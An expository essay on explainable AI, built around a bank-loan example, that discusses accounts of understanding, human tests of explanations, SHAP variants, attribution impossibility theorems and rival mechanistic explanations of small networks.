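A system's reliability also doesn't settle what the bank owes to somebody it has wronged. Suppose the network is right about 99 applicants in 100, but a clerk has entered one woman's income wrongly. Further tests could confirm that the network scores files like hers correctly, because the mistake is in the file. If the bank tells her that low income was part of the reason it refused her, she can send in her payslips to correct the mistake.

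## What it takes to understand a model, and whether explanations help

An applicant refused a loan can correct a mistake in her file only if she understands what the bank has told her. To test whether explanations give people such understanding, researchers first have to decide what counts as understanding a model. Philosophers have two main accounts of understanding. In one, a person understands a thing by having a correct mental picture of it, and in the other, by being able to do things with it, such as predicting its behavior.

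### An inner picture or a set of abilities

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two imaginary computer systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, is a table of measured distances for particular times. The other, EQUATION, uses the formula d = ½gt², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is time. The formula ignores air resistance, and on one test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right while LOOK-UP gets 83%.

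LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding consists of good performance on the test. But if understanding depends on what is inside the system, EQUATION understands them better, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. On this second view, test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding.

Chen and colleagues discuss what machines understand, but the same contrast applies to people trying to understand machines. Suppose one loan officer has memorised the network's scores for hundreds of past files, while a colleague has learned the points rule, including the extra penalty for having both a low income and high debt. The first officer may do better on familiar files because the rule ignores the network's smaller quirks, but most people would still say the colleague understands the network better.

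The inner-picture account explains this easily, since only the colleague has the network's main rule in her head. The ability account can explain it too, because she can predict the scores of files that neither officer has seen. The accounts differ on whether someone understands the network if they know the rule by heart but keep misapplying it, or if they predict scores well but cannot say how.

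Each account has a practical problem. Researchers can't observe an inner picture directly, so they have to infer it from what people say and do. Researchers who measure abilities have to decide how far a few successes generalise, since an officer who predicts well for salaried applicants may do badly with self-employed ones. On either account, a test should measure how well people understand, not only whether they do, because understanding, unlike knowledge, is widely thought to come in degrees (Wei, 2026, *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*).

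### The abilities that matter for AI

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that explainability researchers should think of understanding in terms of abilities. They say a useful account of understanding should draw on the disciplines that study explanation, cover the different kinds of understanding people need, be testable, and show how understanding contributes to goals such as fairness. They describe six groups of abilities, which the loan network can illustrate.

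| Ability | Example | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing that 25 is a credit score | Most studies take it for granted |
| Assessing | Noticing that a refusal is unreasonable | People choose between equally accurate models that work differently |
| Predicting | Estimating the score of a new file | People work out what a decision tree will output |
| Intervening | Finding a change that leads to approval | People say which values would have to change to alter a classification |
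| Explaining | Saying why a file scored 25 | People look for the cause of a model's failures |
| Designing | Specifying a system that scores applicants properly | Speith and colleagues know of no experiment |

The abilities tend to become more demanding further down the table, though explaining and intervening are on the same level. The order is not strict, since someone may be able to explain a score without knowing enough about lending to assess whether it is reasonable. Not everyone needs the most demanding abilities. An applicant who wants a loan next year has to know what to change in her file, while an auditor has to predict whether the network will keep meeting a standard of fairness.

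Krishnan, who doubts that interpretability is worth pursuing for its own sake, objects that such abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than interpretability itself. A person could understand the network but lack the words to explain it. It also seems possible to repeat an explanation without understanding it, or to predict a score by luck.

Speith and colleagues answer that parroting is not explaining and that a lucky guess is not a prediction. Testers can tell the difference by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to predict many altered cases. They concede that on the more demanding inner-picture account of understanding, abilities may be only fallible signs of it. This makes little practical difference, because people who hold that account also have to rely on signs. The choice of which abilities to measure matters more, because a person can have one without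 another.

### How researchers turn these accounts into tests

The most common test of prediction measures simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's output. *ConSim* (2025) divides such an experiment into three phases. Participants first read a description of the task. They then study examples of the model's outputs, with or without explanations, and finally predict its outputs for new cases. Their score is the share of predictions they get right.

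*Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In forward simulation, a person estimates the output for a given input ("Will the network approve this applicant?"). In counterfactual simulation, the person changes a feature to get a different output ("What would get her approved?"). Other researchers use "counterfactual" for a task in which they change the input themselves and ask the person what the model will now do.

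A high score can be misleading without a comparison. If the network approves 90% of applicants, someone who always answers "approve" will be right 90% of the time and understand nothing. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers therefore need to measure the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Researchers can also test whether people notice when the model is wrong and overrule it. Noticing errors requires knowledge of the world as well as the model, so failure does not always mean that the explanation was poor. The easiest test is to ask people how well they think they understand the model. Speith and colleagues would not accept such ratings as evidence of understanding, because people may feel that they understand a model without having the abilities that should go with understanding it.

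*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. In application-grounded evaluation, the most realistic level, experts do their real task with the explanations, as when loan officers decide on real files. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's outputs. In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a measure such as faithfulness without involving people. Most researchers rely on these measures, which are a guide to human understanding only if explanations that score better also help people more.

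### How seldom anyone tests people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined how often researchers test their explanations with people. They searched Scopus, a database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. They read these papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest reported a human study, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

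The true share is probably much higher, because the search could easily miss human studies. It covered only titles and abstracts, and it looked for phrases that paired a word such as "human" or "user" with a following word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "participants". The abstract by Baer and colleagues, for example, describes a user study with 200 people but contains none of the required phrases. The search also excluded workshop papers and non-English papers.

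The total of 18,254 also includes papers that did not need a user study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, though Suh and colleagues think there are few of these. They add that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people. But the error could be larger, because they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, and one in five of those evaluated explanations with users. It is safer to treat 0.7% as a minimum than as an estimate. Even if one in five is closer to the truth, most researchers who propose explanation methods do not test them on people.

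Many of the papers that Suh and colleagues read reported weak tests with people or none at all, and this problem does not depend on the search terms. All 237 on-topic papers used the language of testing with people, but 109 reported no such test. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Of the 128 papers that did report a test, 13 did not say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors.

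### A readable model and a missed mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018; final version 2021), reports the best-known experiments on readable models. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of a feature. Everyone saw the same apartments and model predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see how much each feature counted.

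In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Those who had a model guessed its prediction, saw the real prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see a two-feature model guessed its predictions best. The reported test statistic implies a large advantage over the other groups, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But people who saw the two-feature model did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who used an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it.

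The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference was roughly 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than the gain in predicting the model's output, but it appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

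Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. People who saw all eight features and their weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, so seeing the inside of a complex model may have confused them.

These results weaken one of Rudin's arguments. She expects judges who use a readable model to see at once what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. The participants in these experiments could see the whole model, but many did not notice that it did not compare the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms. They were laypeople taking part online, and a judge with years of experience might do better. A warning was also enough to fix the problem, and a bank that adopted a readable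 model could likewise flag unusual files for its staff.

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Baer and colleagues cite several studies with similar results, and others in which explanations made people rely less on mistaken advice. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Rong and colleagues found in 2024 that the results of user studies often conflicted on how explanations affect trust, understanding and performance. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that findings are mixed on whether interactive explanations improve understanding, and that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do.

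Some of this disagreement is expected, because the studies use different explanations, tasks and participants. When one method helps more than another, its explanations may be more faithful to the model, or just simpler or better presented.

### How correct an explanation has to be

Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wiggly curves and asked them to predict whether an AI system would put each one in class A or B. The system was simulated, so the researchers knew its rule exactly. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place, among other bumps of similar size. Highlighting marked where to look, but not which class was right.

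One group saw highlighting that was entirely in the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the relevant peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted another 20 without it. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the system used.

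| Highlighting in the right place | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the pattern correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Misplaced highlighting clearly made people's predictions worse. At 70%, they were little better than guessing, and shifting the highlighting further made almost no difference. The gap between 100% and 85% could have been due to chance. Baer and colleagues suspect that hardly anyone can learn the pattern below some threshold between 70% and 100%.

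This supports the view that explanations should be faithful, but faithfulness was not enough. With perfectly placed highlighting, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, a score that someone guessing would reach about six times in 1,000. Most of the others got little or nothing from a completely correct explanation. When the researchers asked about the pattern, some participants described only the highlighting, which suggests that they never worked out what it was for.

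The experiment also shows that people can predict a system without being able to describe the pattern it follows. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 described the pattern correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. On the ability account, all 23 understood the system well enough to predict it. Someone who holds the inner-picture account would doubt that the 11 who did not describe the pattern correctly understood the system, although they may only have had trouble putting the pattern into words.

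A developer should not conclude from this experiment that every explanation scoring 70% on a faithfulness measure is useless. Its percentages measure how much the highlighting overlapped with one known region, and real methods go wrong in other ways. Every group had an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether poor highlighting misled people or was merely uninformative.

### Explanations that language models write

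Language models can write explanations of their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict a model's next answer in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" In a second phase, they also saw the model's explanation, either a chain of thought or a justification it wrote after answering.

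In the part of the study with human participants, Hong and Roth chose 50 questions, made seven altered versions of each and used explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model. People predicted GPT-4's answers better with the explanations than without them, and so did two other language models that served as judges on the same test. The judges' average gains were similar for both kinds of explanation.

| Judge | Gain from a chain of thought | Gain from a later justification |
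|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger model | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

The gains are large, but they may overstate how much the explanations revealed about the model. A judge first had to decide whether it had enough information to infer the answer, so an explanation could raise its score by leading it to guess more often. An explanation may also supply facts about the subject. Someone who reads that Aristotle died more than 2,000 years before the first laptop can predict a competent model's answers to many related questions just by answering them correctly. This would explain why the stronger judge, which presumably could already answer more of the questions, gained less.

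The best way to separate understanding of the model from knowledge of the subject is to test readers on questions the model gets wrong. A reader who understands the model will predict its mistakes, where subject knowledge alone would lead them to predict the right answers. Likewise, an officer who understands lending will predict most of the loan network's sensible scores without knowing anything about the network.

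Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated participants can answer without using the explanations. If a simulated participant can work out an answer on its own, its success doesn't show whether the explanation helped. Even one that does use the explanation may interpret it differently than a rejected applicant would, so developers still need to test explanations with people.

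### People who feel that they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips, then asked them to explain in detail how these worked. Most people had overestimated their understanding, and they became less confident in it when they tried to explain.

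An explanation of an AI system can produce the same illusion. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after seeing explanations of it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) likewise warns that giving people more explanatory material may increase their trust without improving their understanding.

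In the curve experiment, 59% of participants who saw perfectly placed highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI system worked. With the worst highlighting, 37% still agreed, although nobody in that group predicted more than 15 of the 20 curves correctly. Participants' ratings of their understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct (between 0.28 and 0.43, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. The ratings were therefore least informative for people who had received bad explanations, who most needed to know that they had not understood.

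The illusion may arise partly because people do not notice what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several kinds of explanation and asked people about what each one stated and what it did not specify. People found an explanation easiest to understand when they grasped what it stated but misjudged what it left unspecified. The loan applicant would make this mistake if she assumed that a higher income would gain her the 15 points attributed to her low income.

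*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) therefore proposes giving people explanations that complement each other. The bank could show the applicant the four versions of her file beside the figure of 15 points, and she would see that a normal income would in fact gain her 20 points.

Self-ratings sometimes agree with performance. *SimXAI* (2026) tested a new component for a system that answers questions about a model, such as "What if the glucose was 50?" In 30 sessions, people answered more questions correctly with the new component, and 80% of participants preferred it. But people notice a system's failure to answer a question much more easily than they notice a false belief they got from a fluent answer. Ratings are reasonable evidence of whether people like an explanation or find it tiring to read, but poor evidence that they understand the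 model. A developer who relies on ratings may choose the explanation that creates the strongest illusion of understanding.

### An experiment that could settle it

Existing experiments don't show whether a faithful explanation of a real model helps people more than a merely plausible one, or more than none. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI system and of the explanation separately, because in their experiment the system was always right. A bank could run such a study with its own loan officers. Its engineers would train a network on real loan files and deliberately give it a few faults, such as taking five points off the score of anyone who applies after midnight. The researchers would know part of how the network works without using an artificial task.

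They would assign officers at random to three groups. One would see only the scores, another would also see explanations that the researchers had checked against the network, and the last would see equally fluent explanations that mentioned income and debt but never the faults. All the officers would predict scores for new files, including unusual ones, say what would change a decision, flag decisions they thought were wrong, and describe the network's rules. They would rate their own understanding before and after trying to describe the rules, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment.

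The groups would have to be larger than is usual. If accuracy in two groups has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the real difference between their averages is *d*, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 6.2 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *d*²

Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, but accuracy varied more than expected among people with fully correct highlighting. Given that spread, they would have needed about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 6.6-point difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% correct highlighting, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level.

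Even this study could not settle whether abilities constitute understanding or are only signs of it, but it could show who is right about the value of explanations. If officers with faithful explanations found more of the faults than the other groups, that would strongly support those who put faithfulness first. If officers with the plausible explanations felt just as confident but found fewer faults than those who saw only scores, it would confirm Jacovi and Goldberg's fear that a convincing but unfaithful explanation is worse than none. And if officers who saw only the scores did as well as everyone else at every task, the bank would have good reason to spend its money on testing the network instead of explaining it to its staff.

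## Whether a model has one correct explanation

A study that compares faithful explanations with merely plausible ones assumes that researchers can tell which are faithful. They would struggle to do so if several explanations of the same network passed every check but contradicted each other. Explanations can also vary because different networks can fit the same data equally well. For example, a bank could have trained many equally accurate networks on the same files, each scoring applicants in its own way. These two problems are easy to confuse but need different solutions.

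### Two SHAP answers for one model

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from the employer (x₂), and the two always agree. Both features are measured in thousands of euros above or below the average. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For an applicant who earns €2,000 less than average, x₁, x₂ and the output are all −2, compared with an average output of 0.

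SHAP divides the −2 between the features by adding them one at a time, so it needs an output for cases where only one feature's value is given. Interventional SHAP fills in the missing feature with values from all applicants, regardless of the given value. Observational SHAP, also called conditional, uses only values that occur together with the given one.

| Features the calculation knows | Output, interventional | Output, observational |
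|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | −2 | −2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | −2 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |
| **Attribution to (x₁, x₂)** | **(−2, 0)** | **(−1, −1)** |

The forms differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. The interventional form breaks the link between the features, so x₂ gives no information about the output. In the observational form, x₂ implies that x₁ is also −2, so x₂ gets half the credit.

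*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that the observational form can mislead, because it credits a feature that has no effect on the model. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that such indirect influence can reveal that a model is using a stand-in for something it should ignore, as when lenders used neighbourhood in place of race. They find serious problems with both forms. The observational form requires another model of how the features relate to each other, and the interventional form runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as an applicant whose two income records disagree.

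Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right form depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default. They then set each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than the observational one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in this kind of model the interventional value measures exactly how much the output changes when a feature returns to its average. But the experiment does illustrate how the observational form can lead applicants to change something the model doesn't use.

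The observational form did better in their other experiment. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. When several genes carry similar information, the trained model tends to use a few and drop the rest, but a biologist choosing genes to test wants to see them all.

So (−2, 0) and (−1, −1) answer different questions. The applicant needs (−2, 0) if she wants to know which income record the model used. If x₂ were her ethnicity, which the bank had left out of the model, an auditor checking whether another input stood in for it would want the observational answer, (−1, −1). They can't tell from the name "SHAP" which one they have. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper that introduced SHAP defined the observational form but approximated it with the interventional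 one.

### When methods disagree

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" for conflicts between explanation methods. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), Krishna's team compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The team also found that the practitioners they studied often resolved such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb.

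A low correlation does not show that any of the methods is wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference the method compares the input with, and which altered inputs count as nearby. They say it usually makes no sense to ask which attribution is correct without stating these choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. People can also exploit these choices, or alter a model or input so that the explanation changes while the prediction hardly does.

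Some disagreements show that a method has failed. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for trained image networks with heatmaps for networks of the same design whose parameters were random. Schuster and Boge report that some methods produced strikingly similar maps for both. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes after training cannot show what the trained network has learned. It may only show the edges in the picture.

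Schuster and Boge therefore also require a method to give different explanations for clearly different models or predictions. They cite an example from Rudin in which a method produced nearly the same heatmap for two radically different predictions. These tests can rule out a bad method, but they do not settle the choice between the two forms of SHAP. If the bank's model switched from using x₁ to using x₂, the interventional values would change from (−2, 0) to (0, −2), while the observational values would stay at (−1, −1). The observational form fails the test only if two models count as different when they give every applicant the same output.

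### What the impossibility theorem says

People often use an attribution to answer a question it was not designed for. If SHAP gives low income −10 points, an applicant may conclude that earning slightly more would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

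Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline:

Σ over j of φ(j) = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get on its own whenever the model adds up separate contributions from each feature. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from a reference input to the real one and adds up each feature's effect along the way.

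An example with one feature shows why this is not enough. Two networks score people on monthly income alone. The applicant earns €2,000, and the reference is someone who earns €3,000.

| Monthly income | Score from network A | Score from network B |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| €2,500 | 55 | 45 |
| €3,000 (reference) | 60 | 60 |
| **Attribution to income** | **−10** | **−10** |

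Completeness requires the attribution to be −10 in both cases, because it depends only on the scores at €2,000 and €3,000. But a €500 raise would help the applicant if the bank used network A and hurt her if it used network B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such pairs very generally, under two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. The models under consideration must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with various straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Suppose a user then tries to tell from the attribution alone which of two behaviours the model has, such as rising or falling with income. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of not reporting it when the other is present,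 both for the least favourable models. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who tosses a coin also gets a total of 1.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real models mislead people. To investigate this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well explanation methods could be used to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

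All the common methods are right about linear models, and the slope of the output reliably predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, so the theorem does not show that every kind of attribution fails. Nor does it show that completeness and linearity contradict each other. As stated, the theorem covers features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. It therefore does not directly cover the yes/no features in the earlier loan example.

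It also doesn't show that a model lacks a correct explanation. A fixed model has one correct answer to a sufficiently specific question. Networks A and B, for example, each have a definite score at €2,500, which the bank can find by running the network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, affect the output. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, this would give a chance of over 90% of detecting an effect of a stated size, with no false alarms.

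### One small network and thousands of mechanisms

Questions about a model's internal mechanism may be harder to settle. The loan network's four scores fit the bank's points rule, which includes an extra penalty of 10 for having both low income and high debt. They fit equally well with a rule that starts at 25, adds 20 for an ordinary income and 25 for an ordinary debt, and subtracts 10 for having both. Under the first rule, the network contains a unit that responds to low income combined with high debt, and under the second, one that responds to ordinary income combined with ordinary debt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would look inside the network to find out which is true.

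Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether looking inside a network always shows which explanation of it is correct. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to check every possible sub-network. An explanation had to state which logical steps the network carries out and which neurons carry them out.

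Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. One starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone. They ran every candidate circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activity.

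The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that might implement it. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. If a group of neurons checks whether both inputs are 1, copying its activity from one run into another should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tested two algorithms this way and kept only perfect matches.

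| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits together | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches between an algorithm and groups of neurons | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches. So the researchers had tens of thousands of explanations, most of them incompatible by the researchers' own definition, even with the question, the network and the standard of success fixed.

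Not all of these explanations are serious rivals. In a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them differ only in what the output neuron would do if both neurons before it were at 0, which never happens for any of the four possible inputs. A researcher could rule out at least one of the two by forcing the network into that state. The 85 circuits may not be rivals either, because one network can contain several circuits that can each compute XOR. Running a circuit alone shows that it can compute XOR, but not that the whole network relies on it.

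The 159 matches are more troubling because they had passed a test in which the researchers altered the network. Some of them may describe the same algorithm in different groups of neurons. But someone who found only one match might have reported that the network works that way, unaware that a different algorithm would have passed the same test.

#### Larger networks and a real dispute

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The numbers fell when they trained a network on several logical operations at once. This gives some reason to hope that networks with many tasks have fewer rival explanations, but the effect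 levelled off after four operations.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. These results don't establish what happens in a language model with billions of parameters. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale should show why.

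Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a real case in which two teams, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, analysed networks trained on the same mathematical task. Both teams' explanations seemed valid, but they proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Wu and colleagues pointed out the conflict and offered a fuller description as a step towards unifying the two accounts. This suggests that some rival explanations are incomplete versions of a better one.

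### Many equally good models

Even if every network had a single correct explanation, training could have produced a different network. Training usually starts from random parameters, so a bank that trains a network twice on the same loan files may get two equally accurate networks that work differently. If applicants with low incomes also tend to have high debts, one network may rely mainly on income and the other on debt. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

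Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the effect into a theorem. They are independent researchers, and their preprint of May 2026 has not been through peer review. They prove that when features are strongly related, no ranking of the features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model it describes.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when somebody retrains the model.
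- It is complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order. Bilodeau and colleagues use the word differently, for attributions that add up.

To prove this, suppose one network relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income first for one network and debt first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking cannot leave income and debt tied, so no ranking can meet all three conditions.

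A computer has checked the proofs, so their logic is unlikely to be wrong, but this doesn't show that real models meet the assumptions. Caraker and colleagues report that 68% of 77 public datasets gave unstable rankings, and nobody seems to have confirmed this figure independently. They also wrongly say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

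The theorem matters less to the refused applicant than its name suggests. She wants to know why this network refused her, and a faithful answer need not stay the same if the bank replaces the network. The Court of Justice likewise requires an account of the procedure that the company actually applied. But she might reasonably object to a decision that depended on the random numbers with which training began. She would then be objecting to the bank's choice of model, and she could not learn that the choice was arbitrary from even a perfectly faithful explanation of the chosen model.

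The Rashomon effect is a greater obstacle for someone who wants to learn about the world. A researcher who concludes from one network that debt causes people to default, and income does not, may be reporting something that only reflects how that network happened to be trained.

### Ways to deal with several explanations

#### Accept more than one

Schuster and Boge favour a strong pluralism, on which people can explain the same thing in different ways and should choose between them according to context. This works well for the two forms of SHAP but less well for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and level of detail the same. If one explanation places a step in a particular neuron and another places it elsewhere, calling both useful does not establish what that neuron does.

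#### Require only prediction and control

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and change what a model does. In a dispute they mention, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can change a model's output by activating a dormant pathway, misleading researchers about how the network normally works. Wu and colleagues replied that people could still use explanations found with the disputed method to predict and control the model.

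That may be enough for an engineer who wants to remove a fault, but it is riskier for someone who wants assurance about untested situations. The two loan rules agree on all four versions of the file, but they give different predictions for what happens if somebody switches off the unit that handles the combination. Under the first rule, the refused applicant's score would rise from 25 to 35. Under the second, her score would stay at 25 and an ordinary applicant's would rise from 60 to 70. So anyone who adopts this standard has to specify which inputs and alterations the predictions must cover.

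If two explanations predicted the same result for every possible test, choosing between them would have no practical consequences. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same experimental predictions.

#### Prefer the explanation with more virtues

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer one that is simpler or explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a framework of such explanatory virtues for mechanistic interpretability. An explanation must first meet their four conditions for validity. Researchers can then compare the valid explanations, mainly by how simple they are, how well they succeed with new data (which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness) and how hard they are to vary.

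An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve it. For an explanation E they define

hv(E) = log(probability of the data according to E) − complexity of E

and call E hard to vary if small edits to it cannot raise this number. Adding "unless the applicant applied on a Tuesday" to the first loan rule would make it longer without improving its fit. Leaving out the extra penalty would make it shorter, but it would then predict 35 for the refused applicant instead of 25.

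But several very different explanations can all be hard to vary. The second loan rule fits the same scores as the first and has as many parts, so neither this test nor a count of parts favours either rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. They acknowledge that researchers have not settled which measure suits interpretability, and the measures can rank explanations differently.

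Whether simplicity picks out one explanation can depend on how simplicity is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that in work on sparse autoencoders, measuring it by description length instead of the number of active features ensured a unique explanation. That explanation may still not be the true one. Simple theories of nature have sometimes proved right, but training rewards a network for accurate outputs and may leave redundant parts in place. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

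A method called compact proofs relies less on taste. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain value. An explanation is better if it allows a tighter guarantee or a shorter calculation. This favors explanations that capture how the network works, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

#### Average over models

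Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different random starting points and averaging their SHAP values. By their account, this reduces the chance that two features swap ranks to less than 1%, but it reports a tie when the data cannot separate them. For a researcher studying what predicts default, a tie accurately reflects what the data can show.

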